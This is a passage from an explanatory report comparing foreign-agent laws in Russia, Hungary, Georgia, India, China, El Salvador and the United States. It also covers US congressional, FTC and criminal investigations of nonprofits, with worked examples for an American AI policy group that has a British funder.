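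| Law | Trigger | Main consequences |
|---|---|---|
| United States, FARA (1938) | Acting at a foreigner's order or request, or under foreign direction or control | Registration, labels, public reports |
| Russia, foreign agents (2012) | Any foreign money, plus "political activity" | Registration, labels, audits |
| Russia, "undesirable organisations" (2015) | Prosecutors' decision | Closure in Russia, prison for participants |
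| Russia, foreign agents (2022) | Foreign support or "influence", as the Justice Ministry sees it | The 2012 duties, plus bans on teaching and state funding |
| India, Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (2010) | Any foreign money | Licence, spending cap, compulsory bank account |
| China, overseas NGOs (2016) | Being a foreign nonprofit active on the mainland | Police registration, official sponsor |
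| Hungary (2017, repealed 2021) | Foreign money above a threshold | Registration, label, disclosure of donors |
| Hungary, Sovereignty Protection Office (2023) | The office's decision | Investigation, public accusations |
| Georgia (2024) | More than 20% of income from abroad | Registration under a hostile label, fines |
| Georgia (2025) | Foreign direction under one law, any foreign grant under another | Registration, prison, government consent for grants |
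| El Salvador (2025) | Foreign money or acting for foreign interests | Registration, 30% tax |

### Russia's register and its extensions

The Russian parliament passed its foreign-agent law in July 2012, after large protests against Vladimir Putin's return to the presidency. The law required some nonprofits to register with the Justice Ministry as "foreign agents", a term that sounds much like "spies" in Russian. It applied to any nonprofit that received any money from abroad and engaged in political activity, which included trying to influence public opinion or sending petitions to officials. The donor did not have to ask for anything in return. A group that campaigned for cleaner rivers and had received one small foreign gift met both conditions.

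In June 2014 parliament let the ministry register groups as foreign agents without their consent. By October 2016 the register listed 105 organisations, only four of which had signed up voluntarily. The authorities had prosecuted at least 58 of the others for failing to register.

Russia's parliament has repeatedly widened its foreign-agent law. It added foreign-funded media in 2017, people who work with such media in 2019, and other individuals and informal groups in 2020. A new law in July 2022 replaced these provisions and removed the requirement of foreign funding. The justice ministry can now register anyone it considers to be under foreign "influence", which can consist of persuasion alone. People on the register may not teach, hold public office, organise public events or receive state funding. They must label everything they publish, and rules issued in 2020 required foreign-agent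 media to make the notice twice the size of the main text. Since October 2025 prosecutors have been able to open a criminal case after a single fine. Since January 2026 foreign agents have paid a flat 30% income tax, while other Russians pay between 13% and 22%.

The evidence behind a listing can be very thin. In 2019 the ministry listed opposition leader Alexei Navalny's Anti-Corruption Foundation over a $50 gift from a Russian living in the United States and about $2,170 from a man in Spain. The foundation returned the money, but the ministry refused to remove it from the register. When the journalist Pyotr Manyakhin challenged a listing in court, the ministry cited as foreign funding three transfers in dollars that he had made between his own accounts.

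Russia's 2015 law on "undesirable organisations" targets foreign donors and partners. The prosecutor general can ban a foreign or international organisation as a threat to Russia's constitutional order, defence or security, without going to court. The organisation must close its Russian offices, banks must refuse its transactions, and Russians who keep working with it risk fines and then prison. The first organisation on the list, in July 2015, was the National Endowment for Democracy, an American grantmaker funded by Congress. The list now includes Stanford, Yale and the University of California, Berkeley. On paper, a Russian group labelled a foreign agent can keep operating with a foreign grant, but it cannot lawfully take money from an undesirable organisation.

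### Hungary and Georgia

Hungary's 2017 law was milder. A group that received more than 7.2 million forints (then about €23,000) a year from abroad had to register as an organisation supported from abroad, say so on its website and in its publications, and report its larger donors. A group that kept refusing could be dissolved.

The European Commission sued, and in June 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the law breached the free movement of capital and the rights to privacy, data protection and freedom of association. The judges accepted that a state may want more transparency about groups with real influence on public life, but objected that Hungary had treated all foreign support above the threshold as suspect, whatever a group did with it, without showing a genuine threat. The EU's rules on free movement of capital also cover money from outside the EU, so the ruling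 also protects European groups with American donors. Hungary repealed the law in 2021 and had its State Audit Office check larger nonprofits instead.

In December 2023 Viktor Orbán's government created the Sovereignty Protection Office. The office could investigate any organisation it suspected of serving foreign interests, without having to show that the group had received any particular sum. It could also demand documents and publish its conclusions. It could not fine anyone, but its targets had no way to contest its reports in court. In 2024 it opened inquiries into the Hungarian branch of Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, and Átlátszó, an investigative news outlet. The European Commission took Hungary back to the EU court that October.

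A bill introduced in May 2025 would have gone much further, letting the government list organisations proposed by the office and bar them from taking foreign money without permission. Orbán's party postponed the vote after protests and had not passed the bill when it lost the April 2026 election to Péter Magyar's Tisza party. Tisza had promised to abolish the office. The constitution provides for such a body, and Tisza won the two-thirds majority needed to amend it.

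Georgia adopted laws with all three kinds of trigger in about a year. In May 2024 parliament overrode a presidential veto to pass a law requiring any nonprofit or media outlet with more than 20% of its income from abroad to register as "pursuing the interests of a foreign power". Most of the country's best-known groups refused, despite a fine of 25,000 lari, about $9,000. In April 2025 the ruling party, Georgian Dream, passed a second law, which carries prison terms of up to five years and which its leaders described as a translation of FARA. Later that month parliament barred foreign donors from making grants without the government's consent. A group that accepts an unapproved grant must pay a fine of twice the grant's value.

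The consent rule probably does the most damage. A group can refuse to register and keep working while it fights the fines, but many foreign foundations will not break a recipient country's law to make a grant.

### Permits and taxes in India, China and El Salvador

Under India's Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act (FCRA), a nonprofit needs a licence from the home ministry to accept foreign money and must renew it every five years. Amendments in 2020 required every licensed group to receive its foreign money through one branch of the State Bank of India in New Delhi. They also lowered the cap on administrative spending from 50% to 20% of foreign money, and banned groups from passing foreign money to others. The ban would rule out fiscal sponsorship of a foreign-funded project and make it hard for a large Indian charity to support small research teams.

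The ministry has cancelled more than 20,000 licences, many because groups had failed to file annual returns. Some other cancellations look more political. In January 2024 the ministry cancelled the licence of the Centre for Policy Research, one of India's leading think tanks. The centre said one reason given was that its policy reports amounted to current affairs programming, which groups may not fund with foreign money. An AI policy group that publishes reports about pending bills could face the same objection. Once the ministry cancels a licence, the state can also take control of whatever the group bought with foreign money.

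Indian courts have given nonprofits only limited help. In 2020 the Supreme Court narrowed a rule against foreign money for "political" organisations, so that it covers groups tied to party politics rather than every group that joins a strike or protest. But in 2022 it upheld the 2020 amendments and held that nobody has a right to receive foreign donations.

China passed its law on overseas nongovernmental organisations (NGOs) in 2016. A foreign nonprofit that wants an office on the mainland must register with the police and find an approved state body to sponsor it. For a short project, it needs a Chinese partner and must file the plan with the police. Officers may question the nonprofit's staff, enter its office and examine its bank accounts. A Chinese university may not accept funding from a foreign nonprofit that has neither registered nor filed a plan. Sponsorship is probably the hardest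 condition for a group working on a sensitive subject, since no official body has to agree and any that does may share the blame later.

El Salvador's congress, which President Nayib Bukele's party controls, passed a foreign-agents law in May 2025. The law puts a 30% tax on money that registered organisations receive from abroad and bans those organisations from activities with "political" aims. Violations carry fines of up to $250,000. A $1 million grant to a taxed group therefore funds only $700,000 of work. Officials can exempt organisations from the tax, so a group needs their goodwill to keep its whole grant.

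### Who must register under FARA

Congress passed FARA in 1938 to expose foreign propaganda, especially from Nazi Germany. The law requires disclosure, but registered agents may still lobby and publish. Under the four-part test described by ICNL (2026), a person or group must register if it acts as an agent, its principal is foreign, it engages in an activity the law covers, and no exemption applies.

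A foreign principal can be a foreign government, political party, company, foundation or private individual, so a small British charity counts as one just as the British government does.

The best-known category of covered activity is "political activities", which includes anything a group does believing or intending that it will influence US officials, or any section of the American public, on domestic or foreign policy. The law sets no minimum. A single meeting or policy report can be enough, according to Covington's *The Foreign Agents Registration Act (“FARA”)* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients. Most AI policy groups do something of this kind every week. FARA also covers public relations work, representing a foreign principal before officials, and collecting or handing out money in its interest.

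Most policy groups meet the activity test, so the main question for a group with a foreign donor is usually whether it is the donor's agent. An agent acts at the "order" or "request" of a foreign principal, or under its "direction or control", even without a contract or payment. Justice Department guidance applies "request" to informal and occasional dealings, although some courts have required a request to a specific person rather than a general plea. The department has also told its inspector general that it looks for signs that the foreign principal gave the agent a task.

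Receiving foreign money does not make a group an agent, but a person also counts as an agent if he or she acts at the request of somebody whose activities a foreign principal finances "in whole or in major part". If a British foundation paid for most of an American charity's work, a lobbyist the charity hired might therefore count as an agent, even if the lobbyist had never dealt with the foundation. Congress did not define "major part", which leaves groups with a large foreign donor unsure whether people acting at their request count as agents.

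Groups can ask the Justice Department for an advisory opinion before they act. These opinions do not bind the courts, but they are the best guide to how officials read the law, and ICNL's *FARA Advisory Opinions Impacting Nonprofits* summarises dozens of them. In September 2022 the department decided that a nonprofit with foreign members on its advisory council did not have to register, because its board and officers were Americans and it acted on its own behalf. In May 2023 it decided the same for a group that planned to lobby Congress to strengthen a foreign country's security, because the group had come up with the idea itself.

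Other opinions are much less reassuring. In October 2021 a peace-building group argued that its grant from a foreign government had "no strings attached". The department still found an agency relationship, because the group had agreed to carry out the objectives in the funding agreement and to submit a final report. Nearly all grant agreements contain terms like these. In December 2023 the department told a group that worked on atrocity crimes to register if it went ahead with its plan to train a foreign government's officials and share information with them. The foreign government would have paid nothing and had no say in what the group told American agencies.

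### The exemptions nonprofits rely on

Covington counts about 550 FARA registrants, a tiny number for so broad a law. The firm attributes this partly to people ignoring the law, but mainly to its exemptions. A group that claims an exemption has to prove it qualifies.

The academic exemption covers people who engage only in genuine religious, scholarly, scientific or artistic pursuits, but under Justice Department regulations, anyone who engages in "political activities" is ineligible. In January 2022 the department told a vice president of a foreign university to register because the job included managing relations with US officials, even though the university received no money from its government. A team that only studies deception in AI models could probably use the exemption, but it would lose it if it also briefed Senate staff on a bill at a foreign partner's request.

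Lobbyists for private foreign clients can use a second exemption if they register under the Lobbying Disclosure Act, a 1995 law with lighter reporting duties. The registration must name the foreign client, and the exemption does not apply if the main beneficiary of the lobbying is a foreign government or political party. FARA.us, a website run by the law firm Caplin & Drysdale, warns that a nonprofit registered only for its own lobbying probably cannot use the exemption for work on a foreign funder's behalf.

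Most other nonprofits with foreign partners depend on a clause that exempts activities "not serving predominantly a foreign interest". For years the department applied this exemption whenever no foreign government or political party directed the work or stood to gain from it. In July 2023, for example, it let a consulting firm lobby Congress for an international humanitarian agency without registering. In late 2023 it began weighing foreign interests against domestic ones, even when the foreign interest was private.

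Two opinions show how the new approach can lead to different outcomes. In October 2024 a consultant planned to lobby on behalf of a foreign nonprofit for wider sanctions on a country's fossil fuels, and argued that the work would benefit people everywhere. According to Morrison Foerster's *New Advisory Opinions Expand FARA’s Reach*, the department replied that the work would serve American interests only "incidentally" and required registration. In June 2025 the department exempted an American nonprofit, even though a foreign organisation could appoint and replace its board members, because its work dealt only with harms in the United States.

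AI safety advocates often argue, as the consultant did, that a global risk threatens everyone. The second opinion suggests they would do better to describe the harm to Americans. In the fossil fuel case, the department also found that the work would directly promote a foreign government's interests, so the consultant might have lost under the older approach too.

FARA.us argues in *DOJ Publishes 14 New Advisory Opinions* that the narrower reading goes against Congress's purpose, because Congress amended the law in 1995 to focus on agents of foreign governments and political parties and to have representatives of private foreign interests register as lobbyists instead. But Congress left private foundations and individuals in the definition of a foreign principal, so the text still supports the department's reading.

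### Penalties and the cost of registering

An agent must register within ten days of becoming one. The fee is only $305 at registration and every six months after that, but the paperwork is extensive. The group must file its agreements with the foreign principal and details of the money involved. Staff who do the covered work must file individual forms, and any material distributed for the principal must carry a conspicuous notice that it comes from an agent. The Justice Department may also audit the group's books. ICNL says employees may fear for their careers if their names appear in the register.

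A person who wilfully breaks the law faces up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. The wilfulness requirement gives nonprofits real protection, because prosecutors must prove a guilty state of mind and even specialists find the law hard to interpret. The department can also ask a court to order a group to register. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit refused to order the businessman Steve Wynn to register, because his alleged work for China had ended years earlier. A group in that court's jurisdiction can therefore end a civil case by ending the relationship, though it could still be prosecuted for what it did before.

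### Changes in policy and rules since 2025

Federal policy on FARA has changed direction more than once since January 2025. That month, in the last weeks of the Biden administration, the Justice Department proposed adding to the regulations its method of weighing foreign against domestic interests. In February the new attorney general, Pam Bondi, limited criminal cases to conduct resembling "more traditional espionage" and told the department's FARA unit to focus on civil enforcement and guidance. She also disbanded a task force on foreign influence.

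By contrast, NSPM-7, the September 2025 presidential memorandum on political violence, directed investigators to look for FARA breaches by nongovernmental organisations with close ties to foreign governments, citizens or foundations. But Bondi's December order on carrying out the memorandum did not mention FARA. In October, the Justice Department had posted seventeen new advisory opinions and taken them down within a week. Several weighed foreign interests against domestic ones, so the Trump administration appeared to be applying a Biden-era proposal that it had not adopted.

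One of those opinions concerned an American group that planned to hold a conference abroad with a foreign research institute and agreed to pay American policymakers' travel costs. According to Morrison Foerster, the department required the group to register because of these payments alone, although the group was spending its own money. An AI safety group that flies congressional staff to a summit it runs with a foreign partner would be in much the same position.

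In August 2026 the department announced that it was considering a final rule with "many, but not all" of the 2025 proposals. Covington reported that the department expected the rule to widen exemptions that corporations and law firms commonly use. The announcement included no similar assurance for nonprofits. Venable partner Meredith McCoy would not be surprised if the rule gave nonprofits less room to operate without registering, according to the firm's *Meredith McCoy Discusses FARA Enforcement and Nonprofit Implications with Politico* (2026). The department set no date for the rule. By late September it had issued a public reminder of the penalties for unregistered agents, but the rule was still not in force.

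Recent criminal cases have mostly concerned foreign governments rather than private foundations. In May 2026 a Miami jury convicted David Rivera, a former congressman, in a case about work for Venezuela's government. That autumn, two weeks before jury selection, prosecutors agreed to defer the trial of Sue Mi Terry, a policy analyst they had accused of working for South Korea. Danilewitz, Chakravarty and colleagues still expected more scrutiny of nonprofits, particularly think tanks, in *The Foreign Agents Registration Act*, their review of 2025 for the law firm Saul Ewing. According to FARA.us, the Justice Department published twelve more advisory opinions in November 2026 and had told half of those who requested opinions that they had to register.

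States have begun to pass their own versions of FARA. Texas, Nebraska, Louisiana, Arkansas and Oklahoma did so in 2025, according to Inside Political Law, a Covington blog. Most of these laws apply only to work for countries that the state regards as adversaries, such as China, Russia or Iran, so a British grant would not trigger them. But they generally leave out FARA's exemptions, so a purely scientific exchange with a Chinese university could require registration under state law even if federal law does not require it.

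### Two relationships with a British foundation

An American AI policy group receives $500,000 of its $2 million annual budget from a British foundation. The grant is unrestricted, which means the group may spend it on any part of its work. Without consulting the foundation, the group publishes a report in favour of mandatory audits of AI models and urges senators to support a bill that would require them.

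The foundation is a foreign principal, and the report and the meetings are political activities. But the foundation did not ask for them and has no power to direct them, so the group is not its agent and does not have to register, even without an exemption. This holds only if the grant is unrestricted. If the agreement listed "meetings with Senate staff" among its goals, officials could argue that the group had accepted a task from the foundation.

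In the second case, the foundation's director emails the group to ask it to persuade two senators to vote for the audit bill, and the group agrees. Because the email is a specific request to a specific recipient, the group becomes an agent when it meets the senators on the foundation's behalf, even though it already supported the bill and the foundation paid nothing extra.

The group could avoid registering under FARA by registering the foundation as a client under the Lobbying Disclosure Act. But if the bill carried out a British government plan, officials might reject this exemption on the grounds that Britain was the main beneficiary. The group could also argue that the audits would mainly protect Americans. That argument would probably have succeeded in 2022, but its success is less certain now.

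Most grants fall between these two cases, because the donor pays for a project and attaches conditions. The Justice Department (2024) published three letters about one such grant, with the names removed. An American advocacy group had received the grant from a foreign organisation for work that included influencing US officials. In September 2023 the department told the group to register as a foreign agent within 30 days, because the grant agreement gave the foreign organisation "direction or control" over the work. The group had already registered as a lobbyist, but its form did not mention the funder.

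The group then claimed the domestic-interest exemption. The department refused in November, saying the money was conditional on the funder's purposes, and gave the group ten days. The group's lawyer called and sent further evidence that the project fitted the group's own mission, that the funder had not dictated its methods, and that the project had continued after the grant ran out. In March 2024 the department replied that it would "not contest" the exemption.

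The group won after seven months of legal correspondence, which a smaller organisation might not have been able to afford. The grant did not change during that time. The department changed its mind because of new evidence about how the two organisations worked together. A group with a foreign project grant can collect such evidence in advance, for example by keeping proposals written before the funder was involved.

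A Russian group in either position would fare much worse under its own country's law.

| | Unrestricted grant | Lobbying at the foundation's request |
|---|---|---|
| Agent under FARA? | No | Yes |
| Must it register in the United States? | No | Yes, unless an exemption applies |
| Foreign agent under Russia's 2012 law? | Yes, because it has foreign money and seeks to influence policy | Yes, for the same reason |
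| Foreign agent under Russia's 2022 law? | Yes | Yes, even if the foundation had given no money |
| If Russia declares the foundation "undesirable" | Keeping the relationship risks prosecution | Keeping the relationship risks prosecution |

The American group can avoid registration by keeping its decisions independent of the foundation. Independence would not help the Russian group. It would have to give up the money, and since 2022 even that may not be enough.

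### Transparency, sovereignty and the European court's answer

Governments usually defend these laws as transparency measures. Citizens can better judge a report or a lobbyist's argument if they know who paid for it, and a foreign state that hides behind a local charity deprives them of that knowledge. The sovereignty argument goes further, holding that foreigners, who cannot vote in a country's elections and often cannot fund candidates there, should not be able to buy influence over its laws through nonprofits. Witnesses at a House hearing in February 2026 made both points about China and wanted stronger enforcement of FARA against nonprofits.

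Foreign governments do exert covert influence, so transparency is a serious argument for requiring nonprofits to name large foreign donors. It does not explain why a grantee that has disclosed its donors should also have to call itself an agent, pay a special tax or stop teaching. The sovereignty argument is strongest when the donor is a state and weakest when a private foundation supports a programme that local people designed.

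The European Court of Human Rights addressed Russia's version of these arguments in June 2022 in *Ecodefence and Others v. Russia*, a challenge by dozens of Russian organisations to the 2012 law. The judges accepted that making nonprofits' funding more transparent could be a legitimate aim. But they found the definition of political activity so loose that groups could not predict what it covered, and they saw no good reason to assume that foreign money meant foreign control. A group could be labelled a foreign agent even if the foreign sum was trivial and unrelated to its political work. The label damaged groups' reputations, and the extra audits, reports and fines were out of proportion to the aim.

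The court concluded that Russia had violated freedom of association, read in the light of freedom of expression. In October 2024, in *Kobaliya and Others v. Russia*, it also ruled against the later versions of the law, which it said bore the "hallmarks of a totalitarian regime". Neither ruling helped anyone in Russia, because the country had ceased to be a member of the Council of Europe, the court's parent body, in March 2022, and its parliament had voted to ignore later judgments. The rulings matter more to the court's remaining member states, including Georgia and Hungary, because the court's interpretation of the convention still binds their governments.

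### Whether FARA is a fair comparison

Russian officials have defended their law since 2012 by pointing to FARA, and Georgia's ruling party says it copied the American text. Critics usually reply that the laws have little in common beyond the name. FARA requires an agency relationship, while Russia's law originally required only foreign funding and now requires neither funding nor agency. Agents registered under FARA can still lobby, teach and raise funds. The US government must also persuade a court before it can force a group to register or punish it, whereas Russia's Justice Ministry can add a group to its list without going to court.

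Critics of FARA accept these differences but consider the American text dangerous too. In *Reforming the Foreign Agents Registration Act to Protect U.S. Nonprofits* (2026), ICNL warns that the law's vagueness lets officials use it against voices they dislike. It wants Congress to limit foreign principals to governments and political parties, which would exclude both British examples. Georgia's experience supports the critics. If officials there can use almost the same wording to threaten independent groups, much of Americans' protection comes from their courts and from officials' restraint rather than from the statute.

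The comparison with Russia is therefore misleading about how the United States has treated most nonprofits, but it is a reasonable warning about what a hostile administration could try. The United States has also used FARA against campaigners who warned about a dangerous technology. In 1950 W.E.B. Du Bois, the civil rights leader, chaired the Peace Information Center, which collected American signatures for a ban on nuclear weapons. The Justice Department told the center to register as the agent of a peace committee in Paris, and in 1951 prosecutors indicted it and five of its officers, according to FARA.us. The judge acquitted them that November because the government had not proved the link to Paris, but by then the center had been closed for a year.

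## Investigations, subpoenas and prosecutions

Du Bois's Peace Information Center won its case, but by then it no longer existed. Nonprofits under investigation today also suffer most of the harm before anyone decides whether they did something wrong.

### What an inquiry costs before any finding

An organisation that receives a demand for records has to stop deleting relevant files, search its emails and have lawyers check them before handing anything over. Suppose a policy group with a $2 million budget finds 60,000 emails that might fall within a demand. A lawyer who reads 60 an hour would need 1,000 hours. At $400 an hour, that would cost $400,000, a fifth of the budget. Software can shorten the reading, but lawyers still have to negotiate over what the demand covers. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation, a libertarian-leaning group, quotes the American Bar Association's antitrust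 section, which said in 2017 that the legal fees for answering a broad FTC demand "can be prohibitive". The antitrust section was writing about companies, which usually have more money than charities.

The group's director and finance manager also lose time because they have to find and explain documents. Employees who may have to testify sometimes need their own lawyers, because their interests can differ from their employer's.

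The files also name donors and record what they said in private. Donors who learn this may give elsewhere, and foundations may worry about being the next target. Talking Points Memo's *How the Trump Admin Has Sown Fear Among Progressive Nonprofits*, based on interviews with nonprofit executives, describes groups hiring lawyers, paying for security and moving to encrypted messages. The lawyers and security cost money even if prosecution was unlikely. One executive said that funders want their foundations to last, which "means keeping their heads down" just when grantees most need money. These are the impressions of people who oppose the administration, and they don't show how much giving fell.

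Publicity can harm an organisation before it has read the accusation against it. One nonprofit learned from a press release that a House committee had written to it, because the letter had gone to a junior employee's spam folder.

Investigators can fairly reply that every inquiry burdens its subject and that evidence of charity fraud is usually in private records. The Capital Research Center, a conservative group that investigates left-leaning nonprofits, published a report accusing the Open Society Foundations of giving over $80 million to "terrorist and pro-terror groups", and Trump asked law enforcement to use it. Scott Walter, who runs the center, admitted to Talking Points Memo that the report contained no evidence fit for a prosecution, but he saw "a lot of smoke" and thought the authorities could reasonably investigate. Open Society called the claims false and reckless. Walter is right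 that the law lets officials begin an inquiry on suspicion alone. An inquiry also appeals to an official who wants to hurt a critic, because it takes little evidence to start and burdens the critic at once.

### What investigators can compel

| Instrument | Who can start it | What it can compel | When a court steps in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congressional letter | Any member | Nothing | Not needed, because the recipient can decline |
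| Congressional subpoena | A committee, often its chairman alone | Documents and sworn testimony | Usually only after the recipient refuses and faces contempt proceedings |
| FTC civil investigative demand | The FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | When the FTC sues to enforce it, or earlier if it is already harming protected speech |
| State attorney general's demand | The attorney general | Much the same, depending on state law | When the state tries to enforce it, or earlier on similar grounds |
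| Grand jury subpoena | A prosecutor | Documents and testimony, in secret | When the recipient asks a judge to cancel it, which rarely works |
| Indictment | A prosecutor, with the votes of at least 12 grand jurors | The defendant must answer the charges in court | From the start |

A letter from a member of Congress has no legal force, but lying in the reply is a crime. ICNL's *Congressional Investigations* tracker, which covers inquiries since 2023, lists letters sent in spring 2026 to universities, Planned Parenthood affiliates, medical associations and environmental lawyers. Members also write to the Justice Department asking it to investigate others, as senators have done with AI groups.

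If a letter fails, a committee can issue a subpoena. A recipient who refuses risks a contempt vote, first in the committee and then in the full House, after which a federal prosecutor decides whether to bring charges. A conviction carries one month to a year in prison and a fine of up to $100,000. Two former Trump advisers, Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, each served four months for defying a House committee. In 2026 House Republicans threatened the Democratic fundraising platform ActBlue with contempt for withholding records, according to the Washington Examiner's *House GOP threatens ActBlue with contempt over withheld records*. ActBlue's chief executive invoked the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. An organisation has no such right, so it cannot withhold its files on that ground.

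The FTC's version of a subpoena is the civil investigative demand. The recipient has 20 days to ask the agency to withdraw or narrow it. If the FTC refuses, the recipient can still decline to comply, and the agency then has to sue to enforce it. Courts generally won't hear the recipient's objections before that suit. The D.C. Circuit made an exception for Media Matters because the group had shown that the demand was already damaging its reporting and its contacts with other groups, and that the damage would continue even if the FTC never sued. The agency argued that the group had inflicted this harm on itself, but the judges had already rejected that argument in the Texas case, where they found it reasonable for Media Matters to avoid creating material it might have to hand over.

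State attorneys general can investigate nonprofits under consumer protection law, and most also supervise charities that operate or raise money in their state. A group that raises money across the country may therefore have to answer to dozens of them. Since the Supreme Court ruled for a New Jersey pregnancy counselling group in April 2026, a group can challenge a state subpoena in federal court once the subpoena deters donors.

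Federal prosecutors investigate serious crimes through a grand jury of 16 to 23 citizens, who meet in secret without a judge or defence lawyer. A judge will cancel a grand jury subpoena as irrelevant only if there is no reasonable possibility that it will produce anything useful. Witnesses who have no legal excuse for refusing to testify can go to jail until they agree or the grand jury's term ends. To indict, grand jurors need only find probable cause, a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt.

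The law requires the FTC to keep most of what it collects confidential and bars prosecutors from revealing what happens before a grand jury. Congress faces no similar restriction, and committees often publish what they obtain. A donor who wants privacy may therefore have more to fear from a House subpoena than from a criminal inquiry that never leads to charges.

### NSPM-7 and the search for funders

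Trump signed the memorandum NSPM-7 on 25 September 2025, two weeks after a gunman killed the conservative activist Charlie Kirk. Its text, published by the White House as *Countering Domestic Terrorism and Organized Political Violence* (2025), cites as reasons for the new policy Kirk's killing, two attempts on Trump's life, a shooting at an immigration facility in Dallas and a rise of more than 1,000% in attacks on immigration officers. Trump concluded that such violence "does not emerge organically" and that organised networks were behind it. The attacks on Kirk, Trump and the Dallas facility gave the government good reason to investigate, but the memorandum cites no evidence that the attackers shared a funder.

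Most of the work falls to the Joint Terrorism Task Forces, teams of federal and local officers led by the FBI. Trump told them to investigate "institutional and individual funders" that aid and abet political violence, as well as officers and employees of organisations that do so. The Treasury must trace the money and advise banks on when to report suspicious transactions. The IRS must make sure that no tax-exempt group finances political violence "directly or indirectly", and refer offenders and their staff to the Justice Department. Before any plea deal with someone suspected of political violence, officers must also ask that person who organised it and who paid for it.

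The memorandum creates no new crime and requires officials to follow existing law. A funder aids and abets a crime only if it intends to help the crime happen, so a foundation does not commit a crime just because its grantee holds a march where some marchers throw stones. The attorney general may recommend designating a group as a "domestic terrorist organization", but Congress has attached no penalties to that label, although it has for foreign terrorist organizations.

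Critics worry more about how officials will choose whom to investigate. Trump listed views that he said motivate the violence, including anti-capitalism, anti-Christianity and hostility to traditional views on family and religion. Millions of peaceful people hold at least one of them. An agent who used the list would be choosing targets partly for their lawful opinions, even if the investigation itself was legal. Concern about AI isn't on the list, but a hostile official might call a campaign against AI companies anti-capitalist.

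Bondi's order of 4 December 2025 set deadlines for carrying out NSPM-7. The Council on Foundations' *Presidential Memorandum* summarises the order for grantmakers. Law enforcement agencies had 14 days to review their files on antifa, a loose anti-fascist movement, and pass them to the FBI. The FBI had to review five years of possible domestic terrorism, compile a list of groups and report every 30 days. It also had to issue a bulletin within 60 days that covered the groups' funding, and offer cash rewards for information leading to the arrest of their leaders. In November 2026 the New York Times reported at least four criminal tax investigations. These fit the order's priorities, but nobody outside the government has shown that they resulted from NSPM-7.

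### The FTC and Media Matters

By the time the FTC demanded its records, Media Matters had spent a year and a half in legal fights over its November 2023 article about X. Musk had promised a "thermonuclear lawsuit", and X and its subsidiaries sued in several countries. Stephen Miller, now a senior White House official, pointed out on X that there were more than two dozen conservative state attorneys general. The attorneys general of Missouri and Texas soon opened investigations, but federal courts had blocked both states' demands by late 2024. An appeals court upheld the block on Texas in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (Senior Judge Edwards, 2025).

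The FTC issued its own demand to Media Matters on 20 May 2025. The demand covered twenty categories, including the group's methods for judging news sources and every document it had given or received in its litigation with X over advertiser boycotts. The FTC also asked for the group's budgets, the data and code behind its studies of online advertising, and its communications with thirteen other organisations that rate or track websites. If advertisers had colluded in a boycott, as the FTC suspected, a group that told them which sites to avoid could well have evidence of it. This would justify asking about the group's dealings with advertisers, but it is a weaker reason to ask how the group edits its articles.

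In July 2025 the FTC refused to withdraw the demand, and Judge Sparkle Sooknanan blocked it on 15 August. The D.C. Circuit heard the agency's appeal on 13 April 2026. A week later the agency told the court it had withdrawn the demand, and the court dismissed the appeal on 4 May, the day the two sides announced their settlement. The FTC's inquiry into Media Matters is therefore over, but because the appeal ended early, the judges never made a final ruling on whether the demand was retaliation.

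Media Matters won at every stage but still faced large legal bills. Under the settlement each side bore its own costs, according to the law firm Wiggin and Dana. The New York Times reported in July 2025 that the group had incurred about $15 million in legal fees in 20 months. It had laid off about a dozen people in May 2024, which its president, Angelo Carusone, blamed on the legal attacks. The FTC's demand came a year after those layoffs, so it cannot have caused them. X's lawsuits and the state inquiries had already done much of the damage, and the FTC added to the costs of a group that was short of money.

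### The Singham network

The House Ways and Means Committee has pursued three US charities funded by Neville Roy Singham, an American who made a fortune in software and now lives in Shanghai. In 2023 the New York Times reported that he worked closely with the Chinese government's media operation and paid for pro-China messages around the world. The three charities are the People's Forum, an activist centre in New York that has led protests against immigration raids and the war in Gaza; BreakThrough News, a left-wing news outlet; and Tricontinental, a research institute.

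Jason Smith, the Republican chairman of the House Ways and Means Committee, wrote to the People's Forum in September 2025 and to Tricontinental and BreakThrough News in February 2026. All three refused to hand over any documents, and refused again in May. Smith issued subpoenas on 21 July with a deadline of 7 August. The House Ways and Means Committee (2026), using figures from a Fox News investigation, wrote in the accompanying letters that Singham's donor-advised fund had given more than $22 million to the People's Forum, more than $16 million to Tricontinental and about $1.1 million to BreakThrough News. According to the committee's press release *ICYMI* (2026), the subpoenas cover communications with Singham and foreign organisations about finances and governance, contracts for fiscally sponsored projects with foreign links, and records of foreign donors who gave more than $5,000.

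Smith mainly argues that Congress must study a real case to tell whether tax law guards against foreign influence. Singham's money passed through shell companies and a donor-advised fund at Goldman Sachs, and no law required anyone to disclose where it came from. Goldman closed the fund in early 2024, after years of grants. Smith's question is a reasonable subject for legislation, and the Times's reporting gives the committee a better reason to start with Singham than dislike of his politics. But Singham is an American citizen, so his gifts are foreign only if he was acting for China or passing on foreign money, and the sums alone don't show either. Donors of all political views also use donor-advised funds to stay anonymous.

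The groups call the inquiry an attack on their opinions. Sundaram (2026) reported in *The People's Forum, NYC-based activist group, hit with House subpoena* that Smith's letters also cited the forum's opposition to the war against Iran and to other Trump policies. The forum's director, Manolo De Los Santos, called the inquiry a "witch hunt" in the style of Senator Joseph McCarthy. Smith says the committee is interested in finances, not speech, but some of his statements make that harder to believe. In February he wrote that he wanted to learn "why, and if," BreakThrough News deserved its tax exemption, which is a question for the IRS. In a June statement, *Chairman Smith* (House Ways and Means Committee, 2026), he linked the network's money to violence and flag burning at protests.

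The groups' lawyers sent detailed objections in August. On 6 October Smith wrote to BreakThrough News again and threatened to question named journalists under oath, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *Rep. Jason Smith targets press as chair of Ways and Means Committee* (2026). WBAP's *Chinese Communist Party-Linked Nonprofits Took Millions In Donations. Now Congress Wants Answers* (2026) reported that 21 people across the three organisations faced questions. Smith's 20 October deadline for the groups to produce the records is the latest step in the dispute to have become public.

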